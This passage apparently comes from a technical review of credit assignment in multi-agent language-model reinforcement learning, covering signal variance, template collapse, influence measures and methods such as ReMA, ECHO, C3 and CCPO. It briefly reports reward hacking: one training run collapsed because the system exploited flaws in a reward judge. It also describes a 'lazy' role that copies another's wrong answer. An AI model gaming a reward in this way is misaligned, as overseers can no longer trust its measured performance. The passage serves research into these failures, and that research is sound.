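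The signal variance falls about 25-fold from the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain, while the total variance rises slightly. Someone who judged the chains by their logged reward spread would therefore conclude that the ten-agent chain is the better one to train. Averaging over four continuations does not remove the problem, because the variance of the message averages is 0.052 in the three-agent, five-agent and ten-agent chains, even though the signal makes up about 27% of it in the three-agent chain and 6% in the ten-agent chain.

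The estimated signal in the ten-agent chain is 0.003, but with 500 problems and this much noise, the standard error is about 0.002, so the true signal may be zero.

The reliability figures exclude problems where either half of the continuations gave every message the same score. In the four-turn workflow, only 163 of the 500 problems remained. The signal variances cover all 500, so they better indicate how much an opening role could learn across a whole training set.

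Chen and colleagues took these measurements on a released model, Qwen3-4B, without training it. The results therefore show that in long chains the outcome depends only weakly on the opening message, not that any agent had learned to ignore it. In the ten-agent chain, the opening role only restates the problem and later agents also receive the original text, so different restatements may be equally useful.

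Chain length and type of role change together in only some parts of this comparison. The two-agent and three-agent chains start with the same reasoner, yet the signal variance falls from 0.077 to 0.014. The main change is an added verifier, which checks the solution and writes the final answer. A verifier that corrects mistakes would reduce the effect of a bad plan on the outcome, though Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Adding steps does not always lower the signal, which is higher when the reasoner and its partner take two turns each than in the three-agent chain.

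A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar drop, with a reliability of 0.71 for the two-agent chain and 0.26 for the three-agent chain.

### Low variance and template reasoning

Chen and colleagues' figures describe a single moment. Work on single agents gives some evidence of what happens when a model keeps training on rewards with little spread. *RAGEN* (2025) trains language models on tasks with many turns and reports a recurring failure, the "Echo Trap", in which the variability of rewards drops sharply and gradients spike. In the follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues describe a less visible failure, which they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies between attempts but hardly depends on the problem.

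They describe this failure with a standard identity from information theory:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

Z is the reasoning text and X is the input. H(Z) measures the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) measures the variety among attempts at the same input, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how strongly the reasoning depends on the input. Training logs usually include only a measure of H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero.

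Their explanation starts from the result that prompts with little reward variance have weak task gradients, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus are about equally strong on every prompt. The entropy bonus increases H(Z | X). Since I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X), I(X; Z) must fall if the total variety, H(Z), does not increase by as much. They also prove that if a fraction α of the model's reasoning comes from a template that does not depend on the input, the mutual information is at most 1 − α times what it would be without the template.

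The argument is weaker for the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference copy that normally does respond to its input. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a model held close to its reference copy keeps a similar level of mutual information. The penalty could therefore undo input-dependent reasoning that the model learned in training, but it would not by itself push the model below its starting level.

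#### Detecting templates

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information during training by calculating how probable each reasoning text in a batch is under every prompt in the batch. They count how often a text is most probable under the prompt that produced it. If the reasoning has become a template, this retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is one in eight for a batch of eight prompts.

In their training runs without a remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a moderate positive correlation with task success (+0.39), while the entropy measures had correlations with the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

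The same test would work for hints. A hint such as "identify what is given and work step by step" is about equally probable for any problem, so a hint-writer that produced only such hints would score near chance. A high score would not show that the solver uses the hints, because the score depends only on the hint-writer, which may keep writing specific hints long after the solver has stopped using them.

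#### Filtering by reward variance

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues update the model only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. They rank the prompts in each batch by variance and select from the top until the selected prompts account for a set share of the total variance. With the share set to 90% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the filter kept an average of 3.2 out of eight prompts.

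The filter generally helped. In one comparison, a model with three billion weights had a peak success rate of 12.9% on Sokoban without the filter and 23.6% with it. In the paper's other comparisons, the filtered result ranged from 23.6% to 38%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Averaged over four tasks, the gain was 6.9 points with PPO, an older method that trains an extra model to estimate V, and 3.7 points with GRPO. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the filter lowered GRPO's peak by 3 points.

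A more direct test sorted the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Success peaked at 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variance, and at 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The measure of input dependence also fell, from 0.95 for the highest-variance quarter to 0.73 for the lowest. In this task, reward variance helped identify which prompts were worth training on.

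The spread of rewards was a worse guide when the environment was noisy. Wang and colleagues made the moves in FrozenLake increasingly random. The filter's advantage lasted up to 50% on the randomness scale and disappeared at 80% to 100%, where most of the variation in reward came from luck. For a hint-writer, the luck comes from the solver, whose success varies even with the same hint.

The paper's theory has a related gap. It bounds the ratio of signal to noise in a prompt's gradient estimate by

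$$\sqrt{G}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}}{\sigma},$$

where G is the group size and σ² is the part of the reward variance that is pure noise. But Var(R | x) already includes that noise, so the fraction is never less than one. For groups of eight hints, the bound is therefore always at least 2.8, even when the solver ignores every hint and the true ratio is zero. The expected gradient depends only on the signal variance, so the proof would also allow the signal variance in place of the total. With that change, the bound is about 0.17 for a solver that follows a tenth of its hints and zero for one that follows none.

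### How filtering can starve an ignored role

Dropping groups whose rewards vary little is common practice, and it often works when one model does the whole task. He et al. compared several ways of handling groups with equal rewards, using a maths model with seven billion weights. GRPO reached 65.0% on MATH-500. Dropping these groups raised the score to 67.1%, and replacing them with fresh samples, as DAPO does, raised it to 68.3% but required 1.8 times as many sampled outputs.

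Applying such a filter to several roles at once could harm a role that another role has begun to ignore. Suppose the trainer pools the groups of both roles and uses Wang and colleagues' rule with a share of 90%. Each problem has four hints, two of them good, and the solver makes four attempts with each hint. When the solver follows every hint, the hint group's expected variance is 0.128. The solver's groups with good hints have an expected variance of only 0.09, so the filter keeps the hint group. When the solver follows a tenth of the hints, the hint group's expected variance is 0.061, while every solver group has an expected variance of at least 0.233. The solver groups then account for 94% of the total variance, so the filter drops the hint group.

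This calculation uses expected variances, and in a real batch some hint groups would survive the filter by chance. But the filter still removes more of the hint-writer's updates as the solver relies less on the hints. In the earlier two-variable illustration, some pairs escaped collapse because a weak signal still improved the hints enough to make them worth following. Filtering out that signal would make recovery less likely.

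Ranking each role's groups separately by reward spread would guarantee the hint-writer some updates, but they might not be useful. When the signal is much smaller than the noise, the hint groups with the largest spread are mostly those whose scores differed by luck.

A filter that ranks problems by the variance of single rewards errs in a different way, by favoring problems the solver gets right about half the time. Compare two problems with equal numbers of good and poor hints. On the first, good hints lead to success 10% of the time and poor hints never do, so the total variance is 0.048 and the signal variance is 0.0025. On the second, the solver succeeds 60% of the time and follows a tenth of its hints, so the total variance is 0.24 and the signal variance is 0.0009. The filter would rank the second problem higher, although the first has almost three times as much signal for the hint-writer.

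Removing groups also removes any KL penalty calculated on them. This may help a hint-writer with its own weights, since the penalty would otherwise gradually undo what it has learned. It may hurt a hint-writer that shares weights with the solver, because the solver's updates keep changing those weights, and the penalty on the hint-writing prompts might have been the only thing keeping the hints close to the reference model's.

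These are predictions, because Wang and colleagues tested only single agents and leave open what their filter would do with several. They note that the filter changes the training objective, because the average gradient over the selected prompts generally differs from the average over all prompts. In a multi-role system, the filter could therefore shift training from one role to another without a visible change in the overall reward.

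## How can one test whether a role's output is used, and what have such tests found?

A reliable way to test whether a solver uses its hints is to change the hint, keep everything else the solver reads the same, and compare the answers. Rewards alone cannot distinguish a solver that ignores its hints from one that finds them all equally useful. Reading the solver's answers isn't enough either. If a hint suggests factoring and the solver factors, the hint may have caused that choice, or the problem may have led both roles to the same idea.

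### Blanking, swapping and resampling

A tester can blank the hint (delete it or replace it with neutral text), swap it for one written for another problem, or resample it by having the hint-writer write a new one for the same problem.

Blanking shows whether having a hint makes a difference on average, so it can miss the effects of individual hints. In the running example, the effects of good and poor hints cancel out, and the solver's accuracy is 60% with or without them. Blanking would therefore show no change in accuracy even if the solver followed every hint.

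Blanking can also make messages seem to matter when they don't. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so removing messages may hurt performance even if the messages contained nothing useful. A solver that always saw a hint during training might do worse without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. To control for this, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays the same moment of a game with the partner's real message, with a fixed dummy text in the same format, and with no message. Any difference between the dummy text and no message comes from the format, and any further difference with the real message comes from its content.

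Swapping in a hint from another problem keeps the format and style of a real hint but makes the content irrelevant. If accuracy falls, the solver was relying on the content of its hints. If accuracy stays the same, the solver may be ignoring all hints, or only those that don't fit the problem.

Resampling comes closest to measuring what the hint-writer can learn from, because signal variance depends on differences among the hints it actually writes. If resampling has no effect but swapping lowers accuracy, the solver still uses hints, but the hint-writer's own hints are too similar in content or quality to provide a signal. If neither test changes the answers, the solver is probably ignoring its hints.

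All of these tests need a control for chance, because a solver that samples its output can give different answers when it gets the same hint twice. If two runs disagree 40% of the time with different hints and 38% of the time with the same hint, changing the hint accounts for only two percentage points of the disagreement.

### Influence as a number

Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication (CIC). For one problem x, in the notation used so far, it is

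$$\mathrm{CIC}(x)=\sum_m \pi_\theta(m\mid x)\sum_y \rho(y\mid x,m)\,\ln\frac{\rho(y\mid x,m)}{\bar\rho(y\mid x)},\qquad \bar\rho(y\mid x)=\sum_m \pi_\theta(m\mid x)\,\rho(y\mid x,m).$$

Here ρ(y | x, m) is the probability of response y after message m, and ρ̄ is its average over messages. CIC is the mutual information I(M; Y | x) between the message and the response, measured in nats. It is zero if the response has the same distribution after every message. The tester sets the message and holds the problem fixed, so the problem cannot create a false link between message and response.

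The response can mean different things. Chen and colleagues distinguish the reward, the final answer and the whole text. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the final answer is part of the text, so

$$I(M;\text{reward}\mid x)\le I(M;\text{answer}\mid x)\le I(M;\text{text}\mid x).$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, the first quantity depends only on success rates:

$$I(M;\text{reward}\mid x)=H\big(V(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_m\big[H(Q(x,m))\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

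In the running example, it is 0.205 nats when the solver follows every hint, 0.048 when the solver follows half of them, and 0.002 when the solver follows a tenth.

A test that measures how hints affect the reward can give zero even when the hints completely change the solver's text. For example, a solver may always succeed but change its method with each hint, or always fail but give a different wrong answer each time. Even when the reward varies with the hints, a right-or-wrong reward can carry at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about them, however strongly they shape the text.

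Low influence at any of the three levels does guarantee a weak learning signal. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by their KL divergence, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_m\big[Q(x,m)\big]\le \tfrac12\,I(M;Y\mid x)$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. If the hint and the text share only 0.02 nats, the standard deviation of Q is at most 0.1. High influence does not guarantee a strong signal.

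The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening even if it considers a message and then rejects it. If a solver discussed every hint but always worked out the answer alone, the hints would strongly influence its text but not its answers. The hint-writer would have no more to learn from than if the solver had never read the hints.

#### Small samples exaggerate influence

The simplest estimate replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. With few samples it is too high, because chance differences between hints look like effects of the hints. Chen and colleagues give the leading term of this bias for right-or-wrong rewards as

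$$\frac{n-1}{2C},$$

where n is the number of messages and C the total number of continuations. For four hints with four attempts each, that is 0.09 nats. The full bias is larger with so few attempts. If the solver ignores its hints and succeeds 60% of the time, the estimate averages about 0.12 nats, more than twice the true value for a solver that follows half of its hints.

Final answers are harder to handle because there can be many of them. Chen and colleagues use the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2N) to each entropy estimate, where K is the number of different answers observed and N is the number of samples. The correction isn't enough when almost every answer is different. If all sixteen attempts give different answers, the corrected estimate of the information shared between hints and answers is 1.48 nats, although with four hints the true value can be at most ln 4,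 or 1.39 nats. A solver that guesses wildly on a hard problem would therefore appear to depend heavily on its hints.

A simple check is to randomly reassign the sixteen answers to the four hints many times, recalculate the estimate each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate. When all sixteen answers are different, shuffling doesn't change the estimate, so the difference is correctly zero.

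Whole texts are almost always unique, so counting them is useless. If the tester can read the solver's token probabilities, a better estimate is the average of

$$\ln\rho(y\mid x,m_j)-\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\rho(y\mid x,m_k)\Big)$$

over texts y written after each hint m_j. This requires scoring every text under every hint, but no extra generation. It is correct on average for the chosen set of hints. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) applies a similar idea to final answers. It reruns the receiver with and without a message, keeping the task and earlier conversation fixed, and compares the log-probabilities of a set of candidate answers.

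#### Influence without a difference in reward

Chen and colleagues measured influence and reward together on 150 maths problems, using the three-agent chain described earlier, in which the first role writes a plan. For each problem, they took four plans and ran the rest of the chain four times from each. The mutual information between the plan and the final answer averaged 0.36 nats.

By the inequality above, that much influence would allow a signal variance of up to 0.18, but the earlier estimate for this role was only 0.014. Among the 75 problems with above-median influence, 23 had the same estimated success rate after all four plans. In nearly all of these 23, either every run solved the problem or every run failed. In some, the plans may really have led to different wrong answers. Others may reflect the small-sample bias, which is worst where wrong answers vary most.

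The researchers also tried deleting the plan, and the effect was not detectably different from that of replacing it with a fixed placeholder. This reduces the concern about unfamiliar inputs for this model, which had not been trained on the workflow. A solver that had seen a plan in every training example could behave differently.

### Informative messages and messages that are acted on

These tests build on a distinction by Lowe and colleagues between positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour. When the team reviewed the measures then in use, they found only one explicitly designed to detect listening, and it had a serious flaw.

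That measure, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, pooled over many games. Suppose a sender always announces its next move truthfully and a receiver always makes the best reply. The best reply depends on the game, so across random games each reply follows each announcement about equally often. The measure is then zero, even though the receiver uses every message. CIC avoids this by comparing different messages within the same game.

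In the payoff-table games described earlier, when each round had a new random table, messages predicted the sender's next action but rarely affected the other player. When the table was the same in every round, the networks never learned to communicate.

The researchers then trained new pairs while replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it, so the original messages could have no effect. The table shows speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own next action.

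| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference, so the apparent announcements came from the design of the network, not from any benefit they provided. Each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal features, and training for good actions separated those features by intended action. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to produce different symbols for different actions. When messages had a separate network, most of the correlation between messages and actions disappeared.

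The evidence that receivers ignored messages came from CIC, but the published values appear to include a constant. The formula should give zero when messages have no effect, yet the lowest possible values in the three sizes of game were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the numbers of available messages (4, 6 and 10). Above these minimums, the average influence was 0.022 nats with two actions, 0.005 with four and less than 0.001 with eight. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) treats a CIC of 1.0, which is below all three minimums, as a sign of extreme sensitivity. Published CIC values can be compared only after subtracting the value an ignored message would give.

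The result suggests that good hints from a language model are not enough to show that a solver uses them. A pretrained model can write accurate, specific hints because it already understands the problem, even if no solver has ever used them. This is more likely when the roles share weights, since practice at solving may also improve the hints.

#### What followed

Later work turned the distinction between signalling and listening into training methods and new measures. Eccles and colleagues added one training term for signalling and one for listening. They caution that most behaviour that satisfies these terms does not earn a high reward, and that most ways of making actions depend on messages are harmful, particularly while the messages are still poor.

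Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, proposed a stricter definition of listening than that of Lowe and colleagues, which requires only that some message changes behaviour compared with silence. Cope and Schoots count how many alternative messages would have led to a different action than the received message did. This count is more relevant to a hint-writer, because a solver could react to the presence of a hint but treat all hints alike.

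Another method is to train a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from the messages it received. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes high accuracy as evidence of listening. But the messages and the actions may both depend on the same situation, so the classifier could succeed even if the receiver ignored every message. The method cannot rule this out because it uses only recorded behaviour and does not change any messages.

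### Language models that follow too readily

Tests on current language models mostly find that models rely on the messages they receive rather than ignoring them. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one model's answer to a second model that also had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema. They compared the second model's answers when the message was hidden, shown as written, or edited to support the opposite conclusion. They tested five receiving models on five benchmarks, without training the models for the task.

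Of the 2,667 questions that a receiver answered correctly on its own, it got 297 (11%) wrong when shown the message. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, the rate was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these cases, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the wrong answer in the message.

A second attempt could change answers by itself, so the researchers ran a control with the same number of attempts but no message. On BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers with the message and two without it. Reversing the message's conclusion changed accuracy as expected in all 11 combinations they tested, with wrong conclusions lowering it and corrected ones raising it. In a stricter test, they changed the stated conclusion but not the supporting reasoning, which had a significant effect in four of nine combinations.

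When the receivers had their own evidence, correct messages helped about as much as wrong ones hurt, so hiding the message barely changed average accuracy, as in the running example. Anyone who ran only a blanking test on accuracy would have concluded that the messages hardly mattered. In all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the messages were less valuable to receivers with evidence than to those without it, which fits the earlier argument that a reader who can see the problem needs the writer less.

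If a solver starts out this trusting, the hint-writer begins with a strong signal. But if the solver abandons correct answers because of bad advice, training would also reward it for becoming less trusting, and it could learn to discount all advice instead of only the bad advice. Gong and colleagues didn't train their receivers, so their results can't show whether a solver would learn to discount all advice or only bad advice.

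### The lazy agent in ReMA

ReMA, a 2025 system that solves maths problems with two roles, provides the clearest record of influence changing during training. A meta-thinking role plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning role carries out the steps. They take turns until the meta-thinking role ends the exchange. Both roles use the same weights with different prompts, and every turn receives the same advantage, based on the final answer.

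*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the roles often stopped contributing. In one example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking role works out the whole answer itself but overlooks the repeated E, so it gets 2520 instead of 1260. The reasoning role writes nothing, then copies the wrong result when asked for the final answer.

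To measure a turn's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. Blocking attention resembles blanking, but it leaves the text in place and acts inside the model.

Before training, both roles had substantial influence. When a seven-billion-parameter model was trained, the reasoning role's influence rose slightly and then fell steadily towards zero, while the meta-thinking role's influence grew. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Telling the roles not to give trivial responses raised the trained system's accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning role still had less influence than before training. In the logged run, the reward fell to zero after about 150 steps.

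#### The proposed cause

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the way the training objective handles exchanges of different lengths. It divides each turn's contribution by T, the number of turns. If Z_t is the gradient from turn t before this division, the contribution is

$$g_t=\frac{1}{T}\,Z_t.$$

When a two-turn and a four-turn exchange both succeed, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much, other things being equal. The researchers found that exchanges with lazy behaviour had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. They conclude that the objective favours laziness because lazy exchanges are short.

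The formula supports only half of this argument. When both exchanges fail, the advantages are negative and the short exchange receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues state that it receives the smaller one, which contradicts their theorem. If short and long exchanges succeed equally often, their advantages both average zero, with or without the division by T. Ignoring clipping, the division would strengthen a preference for short exchanges only if these already succeeded more often. They may have early in training, when the meta-thinking role could solve many problems by itself, but the paper doesn't report success rates by length.

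#### The remedy

Their revised system, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and makes two additions, one of which is a bonus for influence. To measure influence, the trainer masks each turn and calculates how the log-probability of the next turn changes. It averages this change over turns with a similar meaning in other attempts, so that the estimate depends less on exact wording. The printed formula subtracts the log-probability with the turn from the log-probability without it, which would give helpful turns negative scores, so the sign is worth checking when reproducing the method.

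The other addition lets the reasoning role discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. The model first learned this behaviour from supervised examples. The influence and restart terms each have a weight of 0.1 in the final advantage.

The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

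| Model size | Two roles, untrained | ReMA | One model trained with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA did worse than a single trained model at every size, and Dr. MAMR did better. With Dr. MAMR, the revised method, the influence of both roles grew during training. Because the method rewards influence directly, this growth alone would be weak evidence that the roles worked together better, but accuracy improved too.

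On four benchmarks with the 7B model, Dr. MAMR averaged 50.0%. The average fell to 43.6% without the influence bonus, 45.0% with the division by T restored, and 47.2% without restarts. All three altered versions still beat ReMA's 41.0%. Their exact ranking is uncertain because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to the system exploiting flaws in the judge.

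#### Which role faded

In ReMA, the meta-thinking role, which writes the plans, gained influence, while the role that reads the plans and carries them out lost influence. ReMA is therefore not an example of a solver that ignores its hints. If the plans work like hints, the solver became more dependent on them, and in the "ELLIPSE" example it copied the meta-thinking role's answer.

The meta-thinking role reads the reasoning role's results before planning the next step, so the reasoning role is also a writer. This direction is closer to reward-signal collapse, since later turns no longer depend on what the reasoning role writes. But blank and copied replies give the meta-thinking role little to respond to. The study doesn't show whether the meta-thinking role stopped using good replies or the reasoning role stopped writing them. Giving the trained meta-thinking role full, correct replies from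 the untrained model would help distinguish these explanations. If its next turns changed, it could still use such replies.

### ECHO, where critiques stayed useful

In another system, ECHO, the reader kept using the writer's messages as training went on. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic and an agent at the same time, with separate weights. The agent performs tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. It makes a first attempt, and an outside program scores it. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each.

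The critic's reward depends on the improvement from the first score s_o to the new score s_r:

$$r=\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}.$$

This gives more credit for gains near a perfect score. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05.

A second attempt might do better by luck, so the researchers compared critique-guided attempts with the same number of fresh attempts without a critique. They did this early, midway and late in training. The table gives the average gain over the first attempt, in points.

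| Task | Phase | New attempts without critiques | New attempts with critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Early | 0.81 | 6.54 | 5.73 |
| WebShop | Middle | 0.59 | 5.42 | 4.83 |
| WebShop | Late | 0.23 | 7.54 | 7.31 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Early | 0.32 | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| SciWorld | Middle | 0.43 | 3.65 | 3.22 |
| SciWorld | Late | 0.34 | 3.78 | 3.44 |

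The critiques helped the agent more at the end of training than at the start on both tasks, though the benefit dipped midway on WebShop. Meanwhile, the share of new attempts that fixed the problem named in the critique rose from about 75% to at least 90%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that learned to ignore its critic would have shown the opposite trend. Training a writer and a reader together therefore does not always cause collapse.

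Unlike many hint-writers, the critic saw the score of the first attempt when the agent did not. It also kept adapting. Early critiques mostly gave general guidance, but by the end 42% on WebShop and 47% on SciWorld identified precise errors. When Li and colleagues froze the critic and trained only the agent, final performance fell on all four of their tasks. With the 4B model, it fell from 82.9 to 68.6 on SciWorld, below the 79.1 that the agent reached when trained without a critic. They suggest that the agent relied too heavily on outdated critiques. If so, the agent showed the same excessive trust that Gong and colleagues found, and learning to ignore the frozen critic would have helped.

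The comparison with fresh attempts is a blanking test, so it measures the value of having a critique at all, but not the differences in quality between critiques that the critic learns from. Eight equally helpful critiques would produce a large gain but no variance in the critic's reward signal. Giving the agent critiques of other attempts would have shown how much of the gain came from advice specific to its own attempt.

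### The missing training log

No published study appears to have tracked influence, each role's signal variance and the quality of its output together during a training run. Zhang and colleagues followed influence and overall reward during training, but not how much the reward differed between alternative messages. Chen and colleagues measured influence and signal variance on a model with fixed weights. Li and colleagues tracked the usefulness of critiques at three points, without measuring the variance between them.

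A suitable log could use a fixed set of 500 test problems. At regular intervals, the hint-writer would write four hints per problem and the current solver would try each hint four times, giving 8,000 solver runs each time. These runs would measure both the hints' influence on final answers and the signal variance. A frozen solver known to use hints would also try the same problems with these hints to measure their quality separately, because good and bad hints would produce similar results with a solver that had stopped using them.

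If reward-signal collapse occurs as described, influence and signal variance would fall while the frozen solver still benefited from the hints, and hint quality would then stop improving. If the hints got worse before the current solver stopped using them, the hint-writer would be the original cause, since ignoring bad hints is appropriate.

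## Does more precise credit assignment restore the signal?

Several training methods estimate each message's contribution to the final reward more accurately but leave the reader's incentives largely unchanged. They can recover a weak signal that noise hides. But if every message has the same expected reward, even a perfect estimate of each message's contribution is zero.

The approach is older than language models. The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, gives an agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken no action or a default one. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), a 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, instead subtracts the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. A trained critic, which is a model that predicts rewards,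 estimates that average. Among recent language-model methods, C3 compares a message with other messages the role could have written, as COMA does, and CCPO compares it with no message, as the difference reward does.

### Comparing messages by re-running the task

C3 comes from the researchers who measured signal variance in chains of two to ten agents. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, describe it, the trainer does the following:

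1. It freezes a copy of the current weights, runs the whole team on a problem, and saves exactly what each role had read when it wrote its message.
2. It goes back to one of those decisions and restores the saved text.
3. It samples several alternative messages for that role.
4. From each message, it runs all the later roles again until the task ends and a program scores the answer.
5. It compares each message's average reward with the average for the other messages.

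If message j has average reward R̄ⱼ over cⱼ continuations, its advantage is

$$A_j=\bar R_j-\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}c_i\bar R_i}{\sum_{i\ne j}c_i}.$$

Four hints with success rates of 3/4, 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4 get advantages of +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33. On average, Aⱼ equals Q(x, mⱼ) − V(x), the weight in the upstream gradient. Step 4 is essential because a hint affects the reward only through what the solver does next, so the solver must be able to respond differently to each hint.

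Chen and colleagues tested whether a critic could replace the extra runs. They trained a small language model on 400 decisions, each with four messages and four continuations per message, to predict a message's average reward. On new decisions, they compared its ranking of four messages with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per message. The critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29, while C3's estimate from four continuations reached 0.69. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, so C3 was close to the best score possible with this reference. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

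The test used the two-agent chain, which had the strongest signal of the six workflows measured. It also left out 21 of the 100 new decisions because the reference or one of the estimators gave all four messages the same value. The result therefore describes how well C3 ranks messages when they differ in value.

#### Results of training with C3

The main training experiment used one Qwen3-4B model as both a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which reads the plan and answers. Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic that sees every agent's input, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-relative advantage. Each method could score up to eight answers per problem. Messages could be at most 512 tokens, and the results are averages over five training seeds.

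In another experiment, they allowed longer messages and trained each method once. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, longer messages | Four benchmarks, longer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.9 | 88.5 | 63.0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 64.2 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 64.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 65.3 |

With the 512-token limit, C3 led MAGRPO by 8.3 points (95% interval 7.5 to 9.1). With longer messages, the lead on MATH500 shrank to half a point. The untrained model scored higher with longer messages than any trained model did under the limit. Much of the gain under the limit may therefore have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

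With longer messages, C3's training did remain stable, while MAGRPO's later diverged. MAGRPO's final model scored 1.9% on MATH500, so the table gives its results from before the divergence. C3 also used fewer training tokens, at 120 million compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. It saves tokens by reusing the saved text instead of starting every run from the beginning.

These results do not show that the Reasoner learned to write better plans. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four answers to each plan, so the same eight answers supplied the rewards for both roles. MAGRPO sampled eight plans with one answer each. All plans for a problem respond to the same prompt, so MAGRPO already compared them fairly. If σ² is the continuation noise and S the typical score length, the noise variance in the Reasoner's gradient for n plans with c answers each is

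$$\frac{\sigma^2S^2}{(n-1)\,c}.$$

C3's estimate for the Reasoner was noisier than MAGRPO's (σ²S²/4 versus σ²S²/7). C3 had a clearer advantage for the Actor, because it compared answers only with other answers to the same plan.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the restored decisions with complete new runs, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.5%. It fell to 89.2% when they instead subtracted the average score of all the messages, including the one being judged. With equal numbers of continuations, this second change only multiplies each advantage by (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two plans and 3/4 for four answers. This doesn't change the messages' ranking, so the lower accuracy must come from smaller training updates, a different balance between the roles, or chance.

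The Reasoner also influenced the Actor most under the full method, at 0.187 nats, compared with 0.162 without restored decisions and 0.149 with the changed average. More precise credit may therefore make the receiving role more responsive, perhaps because the messages become more useful. However, this is weak evidence about how much the Actor used the Reasoner's plans, because the measure treated the first 256 characters of each reply as a single symbol and put all but the 64 most common symbols into one category. Long replies rarely share their first 256 characters.

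### Comparing a message with no message

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit on attempt j is

$$\Delta_j=R_{\text{joint},j}-R_{\text{solo},j}.$$

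The Thinker gets +1 if the Solver is right only with the Thinker's text, −1 if the Solver is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The trainer then rescales these rewards with running averages, limits extreme values, and normalises the results within each problem.

The next table compares CCPO with giving both roles the same final reward. Both methods use GRPO. The last column shows the CCPO-trained Solver's accuracy without the Thinker. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems.

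| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO | MATH500, CCPO without Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 56.4 |
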